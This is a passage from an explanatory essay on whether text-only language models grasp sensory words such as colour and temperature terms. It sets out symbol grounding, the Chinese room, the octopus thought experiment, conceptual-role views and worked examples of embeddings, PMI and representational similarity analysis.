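# Can language models grasp sensory concepts such as colour and temperature?

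## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of writing. Much of that writing contains sensory words, which are words that people ordinarily associate with a sensation, such as "red", "hot", "sour" or "rough". Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether a program trained only on text can grasp these words.

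A language model trained only on text can correctly place orange between red and yellow, and can predict that a mouthful of soup at 90°C will burn someone's tongue. It has no eyes, tongue, camera or thermometer. What, if anything, does a person grasp about orange or heat that the model does not?

Some people think a language model lacks nearly everything it would need to grasp sensory words. Its words connect only to other words, and they think a sensory word needs grounding, which is a connection to what the word stands for that does not run only through other words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Others think the relations among words preserve much of the pattern of perception, so a learner who has mastered those relations has a real but partial grasp of the words.

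### Three things "grasp" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about the word "grasp", which can refer to at least three different achievements.

Relational knowledge of red is knowing how red relates to other qualities, objects and causes. For example, red is closer to orange than to green, ripe tomatoes are red, embarrassed faces turn red, and long-wavelength light produces the colour. Recognition is being able to pick out a red thing by sight or with a sensor. Experiential knowledge is knowing what it is like to see red.

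Sighted adults usually have all three and rarely need to tell them apart, but a person or machine can have some without the others. A packing-line machine that lets red tomatoes through and rejects green ones has recognition, within its narrow job, but no relational knowledge. Someone who loses their sight at forty still knows what red looks like but can no longer pick out a red shirt. A baby a few months old sees red without knowing any facts about it.

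The best-known case is Mary, a scientist imagined by the philosopher Frank Jackson. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Her relational knowledge is complete. If she is given an instrument that measures wavelengths, she also has a kind of recognition, since she can point it at a tomato and tell from the reading that the tomato is red. Most readers still feel that she gains something when she leaves the room and sees the tomato for herself, though philosophers argue about whether she learns a new fact or only gains a new ability.

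Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, puts a being that has language but no senses in Mary's position. (He claims that language models are in a similar situation, not that they are such beings.) This being could learn the word "red" and use it knowledgeably in conversation, partly through deference, relying on speakers who can see to settle what the word stands for, and partly through a mathematical understanding of how the colours are arranged. But it would not fully possess the concept. Chalmers thinks this limit applies only to some concepts. A concept such as *two* plausibly has no sensory part, so a being without senses could fully possess it.

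The model's answer about the soup is evidence of relational knowledge but not of recognition, which a program without a sensor can't have in the ordinary sense. The colour codes in web pages and source code are a borderline case. A code such as #FF0000 makes a screen emit its strongest red and no green or blue, and a text-only model can learn to name the colour from the code. The code is text but also a measurement of sorts, so whether naming the colour counts as recognising red depends on how strictly one defines "sensor". No answer that a model gives about soup or tomatoes could establish experiential knowledge, because that depends on whether the model has any experiences.

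### How a language model learns by predicting text

Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text is "The soup was so hot that it burned my" and the next word is "tongue". If the model gave "tongue" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that number, about 1.39. If it had given 0.5, the penalty would have been about 0.69. The training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. It then repeats the process on more text, covering trillions of tokens for the largest current models.

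The model improves by learning whatever patterns in writing help it make the next prediction. Some of those patterns exist only because the writers had burned their tongues, even though nothing in this procedure is specific to heat or tongues.

Some models learn from a variation on this exercise, still using only text. BERT and RoBERTa, which appear often in research on colour words, learn to fill in words hidden in the middle of a sentence. ELECTRA learns to spot words that another program has swapped in.

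Developers of chat systems then add further stages of training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists examples of instructions, data for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and records of which answers people preferred. Such data matter a little for sensory words, because the people who write and rate the answers can generally see and feel, and their judgements also convey facts about perception to the model in the form of text.

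A trained model writes by drawing each token at random according to probabilities it computes. A setting called sampling temperature, which is unrelated to heat, controls how random the draw is.

### Embeddings

A language model represents each word or phrase as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers, along with the rest of the model, to improve its predictions. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings. For example, "red" or "orange" is much more likely than "beige" to follow "The sunset turned", and a model that gives "red" and "orange" similar embeddings can apply what it learns about one to the other.

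A real embedding often has a thousand numbers or more, but three are enough to show how the comparison works. Let "red" be (3, 1, 0), "orange" (3, 2, 0) and "blue" (0, 1, 3). The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For red and orange this gives 11 ÷ (√10 × √13), or about 0.96. For red and blue it gives 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1. A value of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Some researchers use Pearson's correlation instead, which is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average from each of its numbers.

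Modern models complicate this because a word's embedding changes with the sentence around it and differs between the model's layers. Researchers therefore have to choose which embedding of "red" to use. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tried three options: feeding in the colour word alone, averaging over sentences from the web that contain it, and averaging over sentences built to a fixed pattern. The patterned sentences put every colour word into the same three frames with the same eighteen objects ("the skirt is red", "the skirt is blue"), so that any difference between two embeddings comes from the colour word.

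### CIELAB

To test whether a model's colour words are arranged as people see colours, researchers usually compare them with CIELAB, a three-dimensional map in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Its axes run from black to white (lightness), from green to red, and from blue to yellow. A lemon is therefore high on the lightness axis, near the middle of the green-red axis and far towards yellow on the blue-yellow axis. Orange is well towards both red and yellow, so the map places it between them.

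The simplest way to measure how far apart two colours are on the map is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the three axes. More refined formulas exist because equal steps on the map do not look exactly equal everywhere.

CIELAB gives positions for colours, so colour words have to be matched to colours before they can be placed in it. Abdou and colleagues did this with a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. The position of "red", for example, is the average position of the chips that people called red. The survey produced 122 colour terms, and the researchers kept the 18 most common for this comparison.

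### Representational similarity analysis

An embedding has perhaps a thousand numbers and a CIELAB position has three, so it makes no sense to compare them directly. But we can compare the similarity structure of a set of embeddings with that of a set of CIELAB positions. A set's similarity structure is the pattern of how alike or different its members are, and structural alignment is the degree to which two such structures match. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, measures this alignment.

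Here is an invented example with three colours. One column gives the differences people report between the colours on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other gives the distances between a model's embeddings of them (1 minus the embeddings' similarity).

| Pair | Human distance | Model distance |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 2 | 0.20 |
| red and blue | 8 | 0.45 |
| orange and blue | 9 | 0.40 |

The two columns use unrelated units, so the method compares only the order of the pairs. In the human column, red and orange are the closest pair, then red and blue, then orange and blue. In the model column, red and orange are also the closest pair, but the other two pairs are in the opposite order.

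A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. One version, Kendall's tau, takes the rows two at a time and checks whether they are in the same order in both columns. Of the three pairs here, two are in the same order and one is not, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. Tau is 1 when the orders agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average when they are unrelated.

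Three colours are too few for a useful test. Three rows can be ordered in only six ways, so a model with meaningless embeddings would get a perfect score of 1 one time in six. Eighteen colours give 153 pairs, so a high score is much less likely to arise by chance. Abdou and colleagues also repeated the comparison after shuffling the colours' CIELAB positions among the words, to check that any apparent match depended on each word having its own colour.

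They converted CIELAB distance to a similarity with the formula exp(−0.001 × distance²). Colours 10 units apart get a similarity of 0.90, colours 30 apart get 0.41, and colours 60 apart get 0.03. The formula reflects an idea from psychology that beyond a certain distance, more distance doesn't make two colours look more different. The conversion never changes which of two pairs is closer, so it doesn't affect a rank correlation.

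A high score is evidence of relational knowledge, one of the three kinds of grasp. A system's table of distances could match the human table perfectly even if the system could not pick out a red object, let alone see one.

### Text-only and image-trained models

A text-only model is a language model trained only on written text. An image-trained model is also trained on images. Most of the leading models of 2026 are image-trained. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained that model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images, as well as audio and video, partly as transcripts. OpenAI says the same figures apply to later releases of the model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same ranges for the text and images used to train Claude Opus 5, and lists no audio or video. Google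 DeepMind lists text, code, images, audio and video as training data for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025).

Developers often include images in the main training rather than adding them later. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes joint training on about 15 trillion mixed text and image tokens. The model's successor, Kimi K3, uses visual information directly to predict the next token, according to Cheng's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality*.

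The exceptions are mostly Chinese. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for its V4 models, published in April, lists text as their only modality, and Cheng describes the latest general-purpose models from Z.ai and Tencent as primarily text-based too. A system built on such a model can still handle a photograph if another program first converts it into words or labels, but the language model itself receives only text. In August 2026, however, DeepSeek released a version of V4 that accepts images, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026).

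Whether a model trained on images has a sense is a further question. Chalmers distinguishes three elements in the ordinary idea of sensing: input from the outside world, sensory experience, and a picture-like form of representation. An image-trained model has input from the outside world, but so does a text-only model, in a way. Whether it has sensory experience depends on whether these models are conscious at all, and it is doubtful that its representation is picture-like, because image files are normally digital. Image input does make recognition possible. For example, a model can pick out the red car in a photograph.

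So the text-only model is now mainly a useful test case. If it places orange between red and yellow, the information must have been in its training text, whereas an image-trained model may have got it from photographs. BERT and its relatives are small and old by current standards, but they are useful here because they were trained only on text. A study that puts typed questions about colour to a recent commercial model has usually tested an image-trained model, even if the experiment itself includes no images.

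## The case that sensory words need contact with the senses

The best-known argument for this view, from Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), is older than language models. Harnad was responding to the theory that the mind works like a computer program, and that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Such a program can distinguish "red" from "green" only by the shapes of the words. People who read its output can take "red" to mean red, but Harnad asked how the word could mean anything to the program.

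### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written for Chinese speakers would look up a character and find only other characters, which lead to more characters, and so on without end. Harnad thinks this would be very hard for an adult who speaks another language, but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts in similar conditions. They could use their first language and their knowledge of the world to guess what the writers were likely to be writing about. Someone learning a first language from the dictionary alone would have nothing to base a guess on. Harnad thinks nobody could do this, and that a system with only symbols is in the same position.

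English dictionary definitions are circular too. A dictionary might define "red" as the colour of blood, "blood" as the red liquid that the heart pumps, and "colour" as a property such as red or green. A reader who knows none of these words can't work out what they mean without something beyond the definitions, such as the experience of seeing red things.

A definition only helps someone who already understands the words in it. If people learned every word from definitions, they could never understand a first one, so they must learn some words another way. Harnad proposes that they learn these by sorting things with their senses. A child learns to tell which things are red and attaches the word to those. Once the child knows enough words of this kind, they can learn the rest from definitions. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a striped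 horse, could pick out a zebra the first time they saw one, because the definition connects "zebra" to things they can already recognise.

The circularity shows that definitions can't be the only source of meaning, but it leaves open whether the senses are the only other source. Harnad presented his proposal as one candidate solution. People who think a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference and in relation to other concepts, accept that definitions are circular but deny that this is a problem.

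### From the eye to the word "red"

Harnad's proposal has three layers, which he illustrates with horses. They are easier to see with colour.

Light from a ripe tomato reaches three kinds of cone cell in the eye, which respond most to long, medium and short wavelengths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tomato in sunlight produces responses of 80, 20 and 4, and an orange beside it produces 80, 50 and 4. An iconic representation is an internal copy of such a pattern, much as a photograph is a copy of a scene. A person can compare two copies to judge whether two things look the same and how different they look. The tomato and the orange differ by a total of 30, all in the medium-wavelength cones.

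A learner can't tell which things are red from copies alone. If a cloud halves the light on the tomato, the responses to it fall to 40, 10 and 2, a total difference of 52 from the responses in sunlight. Judged by copies alone, the sunlit tomato is more like the orange than like itself in the shade. The learner needs a feature that stays the same when the light changes. The ratio of the long-wavelength response to the medium-wavelength response would work in this example, since it is 4 for the tomato in both conditions and 1.6 for the orange. A categorical representation is a filter that keeps only features like this, which reliably separate members of a category from everything a person might confuse with them.

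People learn most of these filters, such as the one for recognising a horse, by trial and error. Colour may be an exception. Harnad (2024) argues in *Language Writ Large* that people are born with detectors for the main colours. He points out that a blue and a green look more different than two greens whose wavelengths are equally far apart, even to people whose language has a single word for blue and green.

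The last layer is the symbol. A person who says "red" whenever the filter responds has named a category, but Harnad doesn't think the name means anything yet. A packing-line machine that separates red tomatoes from green ones gets this far. "Red" becomes a meaningful symbol when its user can also combine it with other words into descriptions that could be true or false, such as "a robin is a small brown bird with a red breast". On this account, a text-only model also lacks part of what "red" requires, because it can combine the word with others but has no filter that responds to the colour.

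Harnad suggested in 1990 that neural networks could learn the filters from examples paired with names, which is roughly how many image-trained models learn to recognise objects. He aimed his argument at programs that follow explicit rules about symbols, but it also applies to text-only language models, which are neural networks that calculate with embeddings. The dictionary problem comes from having only words to learn from, however a system processes them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière rename the problem for these newer systems and ask whether anything inside a model trained only on text represents something beyond patterns in language.

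### The Chinese room

Harnad built on a 1980 argument by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined sitting in a room with rules for answering questions in Chinese. Searle receives strings of characters, matches their shapes against the rules, and sends out strings that Chinese speakers accept as sensible answers, even though he doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same rules does nothing more than Searle does, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

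Harnad accepts this conclusion. The symbols in such a system, like the words in a book, have meaning only for the people who read them.

Searle and Harnad disagree about whether a body would help. Searle thought that putting the computer inside a robot with a camera would change nothing, because the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. Harnad thinks the argument fails against a robot. Searle can take the computer's place because a program is the same no matter what runs it, even a man with a rulebook, but this isn't true of sensing and moving. Someone who works through a robot's calculations by hand hasn't detected any light or picked anything up, so he hasn't done everything the robot does.

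Harnad's test for grounding is whether a system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to as well as a person can. He wrote that passing would not guarantee "subjective meaning", and he later treated the question of why anyone feels anything as a separate and harder problem. His argument is therefore about recognition, not experiential knowledge. A text-only model can't pick out a red tomato by sight, but people disagree about whether this shows that "red" means nothing to the model, however much relational knowledge it has.

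Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an internal state could represent something in the world even if the system containing it has no mind, understanding of language or consciousness. In 1990, Harnad limited his claim about grounding to theories of how minds work, and said that a program that does its job without grounding does not need it.

### Does every sensory word need its own tie?

The dictionary argument shows at most that *some* words need a connection to something outside language. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, estimated how many in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014). They turned four English dictionaries into networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. To learn the other words from definitions alone, a reader must already know at least one word in every circle of definitions, so the researchers looked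 for the smallest set of words that includes at least one from each circle.

The sets were small. They contained 373 and 452 words for the two learners' dictionaries and about 1,100 and 1,400 for the two larger ones, or between 1% and 2% of each dictionary's words. The figures for the larger dictionaries are close approximations, and the method counts only the most common meaning of each word and ignores grammar. Each dictionary also has a huge number of different smallest sets, so there is no single list of words that everyone has to learn through the senses.

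A reader who learns "red" by sight breaks both circles of definitions around it, the one through "blood" and the one through "colour". But a reader who already knew "blood" and "colour" could learn "red" from its definition, without a separate sensory tie, so "red" has the same status in the network of definitions as "zebra".

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that people have to experience a new sensation to know what the word for it refers to. They have to see ochre, for example, or smell something acetic. I think "ochre" is a poor example. Ochre is a brownish yellow, and someone who has seen brown and yellow could probably find it on a paint chart from that description, just as someone who has seen horses and stripes could find a zebra from being told that it looks like a striped horse.

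"Acetic", which describes the sharp smell of vinegar, is a better example. No combination of colour words would let someone who had never smelled anything recognise that smell.

So a more defensible version of the claim is that each family of sensations needs some first-hand contact, after which descriptions can fill in the gaps. Even this is hard to reconcile with one of Harnad's own examples. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two. Harnad says that she grounded enough words through her remaining senses to learn language, and that she could then ground all the others through words. Those others would include "red", so on his account a person can have a grounded word for a colour without being able to see colours.

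The two claims are compatible only if a word can be grounded without knowing what the sensation it names is like. Keller's "red" would then have a meaning even if she didn't know what seeing red is like, because a chain of descriptions would connect it to things she could touch, taste and smell. She would differ from a text-only model in having some words tied directly to the world, a difference that isn't specific to colour.

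### Chatbots, and the reply that a corpus is not a dictionary

In *Language Writ Large*, which he wrote as a dialogue with OpenAI's GPT-4, Harnad says that GPT-4 lacks grounding "completely, not partially". A description can ground a new word only for someone who has already grounded the words in the description, so no amount of reading can give grounded words to a system that starts with none. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues instead that grounding comes in degrees and that language models already have an elementary form of it.

 

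A chatbot can still ground words for other people. Suppose someone stranded on an island has to live on mushrooms, and a chatbot tells them that the poisonous ones have red caps with white spots. The advice works if the person can recognise red and white. The chatbot doesn't need to recognise them, any more than a field guide does. On this view, a chatbot's useful answers about red things are not evidence that its own word "red" is grounded.

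An obvious reply is that language models learn from much more than a dictionary, which gives each word only a line or two. A large collection of text contains millions of uses of "red" by people who were looking at sunsets, rashes and traffic lights, and the pattern of those uses reflects how things are connected in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) presents the computer scientist Anders Søgaard's version of this reply. He argues that words for things that are connected in the world end up close together in a model's embeddings, and that they are also closely connected in people's minds. The paper suggests that, if this is right, it offers a compelling solution to the grounding problem.

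Harnad anticipated the reply in a 1990 footnote, where he wrote that the task would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature as with a dictionary. In 2024 he called a language model a "super-dictionary", which can describe a category at any length but is as ungrounded as an ordinary dictionary. He admits he is surprised by how well GPT-4 performs, and suggests that very large collections of text contain helpful regularities that smaller ones don't reveal. He thinks these regularities improve a model's answers by restricting what it is likely to say, but don't connect its words to anything except other words.

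The footnote contains little argument for this claim, and the dictionary example is persuasive partly because a dictionary contains so little. Researchers have trained programs to translate between two languages using separate collections of text in each, with no dictionary and no paired sentences. This works because the patterns in the two languages are similar enough to match up. It is evidence that text contains far more structure than the example of circular definitions suggests. But the programs still only connect words to other words, so their success doesn't refute Harnad. It is still disputed whether a sufficiently detailed pattern could identify the things that the words stand for.

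### The octopus

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) apply the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which connects form to something outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker might use it to communicate, and understanding as working out i from e. A model trained only to predict text is given many expressions but never the i that goes with each, so they argue that it can't learn the connection.

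Their main example is a very intelligent octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk well. Then A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks B to build one. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends back the kind of praise B used to send. A accepts the reply, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus has no idea what A means and can't help.

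Unlike a text-only model, Bender and Koller's octopus presumably has senses, but nothing it senses is ever paired with a word. Their example differs a little from Harnad's because they argue that having senses isn't enough unless the learner can connect them to language. They support this with research on infants, who learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after a few sessions with a live speaker but not from television. This is evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't rule out other ways of learning.

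The example also contains a prediction about behaviour, which now looks wrong. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, how to use some sticks against a bear, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can explain how to build a catapult. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people constantly think of new things to say, but language models generalise to new requests without doing so.

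This doesn't refute their claim about meaning, because they could say that good answers still get their meaning from the reader. Their argument also covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from data that goes beyond form, such as sentence pairs that people have labelled to show how the two sentences relate. Most chatbots have had further training on people's judgements, so the strict argument may not apply to them.

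Bender and Koller also allow that models learn "some reflection of meaning" from text, including which words are similar. A model that places orange between red and yellow has learned such a reflection, and part of the disagreement is over whether that counts as a partial grasp of the words or no grasp at all.

### Sensation as part of the concept

Harnad thinks the senses connect a word to what it stands for. Concept empiricists go further and hold that sensory material partly makes up the concept itself. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz are prominent defenders of this view. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) summarises their joint work as claiming that people form representations when they perceive things and later reuse them to think about those things. On this view, thinking about a red apple partly reactivates the brain activity involved in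 seeing one.

The rival view is that the mind translates perceptions into symbols that, like written words, have no sensory character. Barsalou objects that it is unclear how this translation could work. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) discusses this objection alongside Harnad's problem. Concept empiricism avoids the objection because it needs no translation, but it has trouble explaining arithmetic and grammar, which seem to depend on abstract symbols. Prinz and Barsalou answer that people can combine perceptual representations systematically, much as they combine words.

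If concept empiricism is right, a text-only model lacks both a link between "red" and red things and part of what makes up the human concept of red. No description could supply that part. This is the strongest reason to think that each sensory word needs its own sensory basis. But the theory is about human concepts. If true, it would imply that a model's concept of red differs from a sighted person's, which few people deny. Showing that the model has no concept of red at all would require a further argument. Its defenders also have to say what blind people have in place of a sighted person's concept.

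### Getting round the problem with borrowed grounding

If text-only models have no grounding, their success with sensory words needs an explanation. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that the models get round the grounding problem rather than solve it, because the people who wrote their training text had already solved it. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow and felt how cold it is. That experience shapes the text, from which the model learns, for instance, that people contrast "hot" with "cold". Floridi and colleagues describe this as learning patterns in how people talk about the world, as opposed to patterns in the world.

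They set out the argument in category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents things as objects and the relations between them as arrows. In their diagram, a person can reach conclusions about the world by reading reliable material or by asking a language model and interpreting its output. The model's answer is sound if every claim in it is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from the reliable material:

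P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the person's situation, including what they want to know, and the two sets contain the claims reached by each route. If a model says that a soup at 90°C is dangerously hot and also good for burns, but reliable sources support only the first claim, the answer fails the test. The diagram also has an arrow for direct experience from people to the world, but none from the model.

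The mathematics makes the position clearer but doesn't prove it. Floridi and colleagues left the arrow from the model to the world out of their diagram because they think no such connection exists, so its absence can't be evidence that they're right. The case depends on their reasons for thinking so.

One reason to doubt that language models grasp sensory words is that they are connected to the world through other people, though people learn much of what they know that way too. Someone who has never been to Paris can learn from a book that it is the capital of France, and Floridi and colleagues count this as a genuine connection to Paris. They treat the model differently because people have sensory experience and also belong to a community in which they can ask for reasons and have to answer for what they say. Belonging to such a community has little to do with the senses, since a robot with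 excellent colour vision could still fail to meet that condition.

They also deny that images would help. They say a photograph is a representation that people made with a device, so a model that learns to match "red" with pixels is matching one representation with another. They say much the same about robots, whose sensors produce data for a program to process. This is close to Searle's view that a camera would only deliver more symbols. Harnad, by contrast, thinks a robot that could recognise and handle things as people do would have grounded words.

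This reply applies equally to the human brain, which receives nerve impulses from the eye, not red light. If a camera's output is only a representation, it isn't obvious why the eye's output should be anything more. Floridi and colleagues answer that human perception is richer, is tied to action, and gives people "experiential access" to the world. Richness and action are matters of degree, and engineers could add more of both. If experience is what counts, the argument is about experiential knowledge after all, and a model's success at describing or recognising red things could not settle it.

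## The case that relations among words are enough

Harnad's dictionary and Bender and Koller's octopus rest on the assumption that a word gets its meaning from a connection to what it stands for. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject this assumption. They think a concept's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, and that a model can learn a good deal about that role from text. If they are right, a text-only model can have part of the meaning of "red" without any contact with red things.

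According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of gummed paper, but Piantadosi and Hill point out that a stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. Some stamps are already just barcodes. Nobody learned the word by seeing all these things, yet people accept them as stamps because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery: you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When one of those concepts changes, the concept of a stamp changes too. For example, once people had credit cards, they didn't need to be taught separately that they could buy stamps with them.

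Physics provides a second example. The equation f = m × a (force equals mass times acceleration) relates three quantities without defining any of them. Most people who use it can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they know that doubling the force on an object doubles its acceleration, and their thoughts about force are clearly not meaningless.

Neither example is about a sensation, but part of the account still applies to "red". Someone who knows that steel glows red before orange as it heats up can infer that a red-hot bar is cooler than an orange-hot one. Someone who knows that nothing is red and green all over can infer that a wholly red apple has no green on it. A model that reliably makes such inferences has some of the conceptual role of "red", whether or not it can see.

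Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not others. They accept that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns language only from intercepted messages, is missing some parts of concepts, such as what a coconut looks like. They compare the octopus to people who don't know that water is H₂O. Those people can't identify water by its chemistry, but they still have a concept of water, and learning the chemistry makes that concept richer.

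The comparison is less convincing for colour. People who know no chemistry can still pick out water by looking at it or tasting it, whereas a text-only model, which cannot see red, has no other way of picking it out. How red looks also seems more central to the concept of red than chemical composition is to the everyday concept of water.

Researchers also disagree about how much a conceptual role includes. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that explain meaning by inference need some interaction with the world. On such a theory, the role of "cat" includes the step from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat", as well as the steps from one sentence to another. If the role of "red" includes a step like that, a text-only model lacks what Harnad says it lacks. In that case, the conceptual-role view supports only a partial grasp of "red", which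 is roughly what Piantadosi and Hill claim.

### How perception leaves a pattern in text

A model can learn conceptual roles from text only if text contains evidence of them. Piantadosi and Hill think it does, because people's concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces those movements.

For sensory words, the process starts with perception. People see that the sky at dusk is reddish, and they write "red" and "orange" near "sunset" more often than they write "blue" there. No writer has to record that orange looks like red. An invented example shows how a program could work it out anyway. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 places where one of three colour words appears near one of four nouns:

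| | sunset | fire | sea | ice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 160 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| orange | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| blue | 40 | 60 | 250 | 150 | 500 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |

"Red" appears near "sunset" more than three times as often as "orange" does, but that is because "red" is a commoner word in this collection. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

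PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the share of the 1,000 places that contain both words, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares that contain each word. "Orange" is in 0.1 of the places and "sunset" is in 0.25, so by chance they would appear together in 0.025. They actually appear together in 0.05, twice as many, so the PMI is log₂ 2, or 1. "Blue" and "sunset" appear together in 0.04 of the places, when chance would give 0.125. The ratio is 0.32, so the PMI is −1.64. A positive PMI means that two words appear together more often than they would by chance, and a negative PMI means that they appear together less often.

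| | sunset | fire | sea | ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.68 | 0.68 | −1.58 | −1.00 |
| orange | 1.00 | 0.26 | −1.58 | −1.00 |
| blue | −1.64 | −1.06 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Each row is a simple embedding of a colour word. The cosine similarity of "orange" and "red" is 0.97, and that of "orange" and "blue" is −0.79. "Orange" is therefore much nearer to "red" than to "blue", even though none of the counts compares one colour with another. The result would be the same if no sentence in the collection contained both "red" and "orange".

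Language models are fairly closely related to a table like this, although they don't build one and look things up in it. Ramidi and Scharp point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that one common method of training word embeddings amounts to compressing a table of which words tend to appear together.

The example's four nouns suit it, but in real text "orange" is also a fruit and "blue" is also a mood, so a model has to separate a word's meanings before the pattern reflects colour. The pattern may also be too coarse to capture much about a sensation. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Louwerse and Connell, who used the words that appear near a given word to predict which of the senses it relates to. The method worked only at a coarse level, and knowing that a word is about touch is much less than knowing how rough sandpaper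 feels.

Piantadosi and Hill caution against being too confident about what text leaves out. Mathematicians have shown that a recording of a single changing quantity can sometimes be used to reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions. Text might be the same kind of limited recording of human thought. The mathematical result doesn't show that it is, but it shows that intuition is a poor guide to how much a limited recording contains.

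### From a map of words to the things themselves

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a word can have much of its meaning without reference. Søgaard makes the bolder claim that the relations among words can determine what the words refer to.

Søgaard imagines a radio tuned to a talk station, a camera with a single pixel, and a pattern-recognition program. From the contexts in which people on the radio use colour words, the program builds a map of the words, with "violet" close to "purple". The camera provides a map of colours. If the two maps have the same shape, the program can lay one over the other and match each word to its colour, although nobody has ever shown it a colour and named it. He thinks this would fail only if the map were too regular. If every colour were equally far from every other, for example, any word would fit any colour.

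He also tried something similar with real models. He took word embeddings from BERT and image embeddings from a vision model, and used some matched pairs, such as a picture of an apple and the word "apple", to work out how to convert one kind of embedding into the other. He then tested the conversion on images he had not used to work it out. For 68% of the things pictured, the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059 candidates.

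This result is impressive, but it supports a weaker claim than the radio does. Someone had to supply the matched pairs, which tie words directly to images. The result shows that relations can extend a limited number of these ties to many other words. Harnad already accepts this, and his zebra example works in much the same way.

The real test is matching without any pairs, and some evidence suggests this is possible. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched images to ten category names using only the similarity structures of a vision model and a language model. They got 51% right, where guessing would get 10%. However, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) say in *Back into Plato's Cave* that such results come from restricted settings and don't scale to realistic collections of images and text.

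Even if Søgaard's argument succeeded completely, a text-only model still couldn't recognise colours without a sensor such as a camera. The argument would show that the model had already learned the hard part, and that a sensor could supply the rest without anyone teaching the model to name colours.

### Do text and images lead to the same structure?

The radio can match its maps only if text and images produce maps of the same shape. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they increasingly do, as neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a single statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. On this view, images and text are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could work out from either what that world is like.

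They support the claim with a proof about an idealised world. Suppose the world is a series of events, each of which produces one unique picture and one unique sentence. Two pictures then occur close together in time exactly as often as the two matching sentences do, so the PMI table for the pictures is identical to the one for the sentences. One network trains on the pictures and another on the sentences, and each learns to tell pairs that really occurred together from random pairs. If training goes perfectly, multiplying two embeddings position by position and adding up the results gives the pair's PMI plus a constant. Both networks therefore have the same similarity structure.

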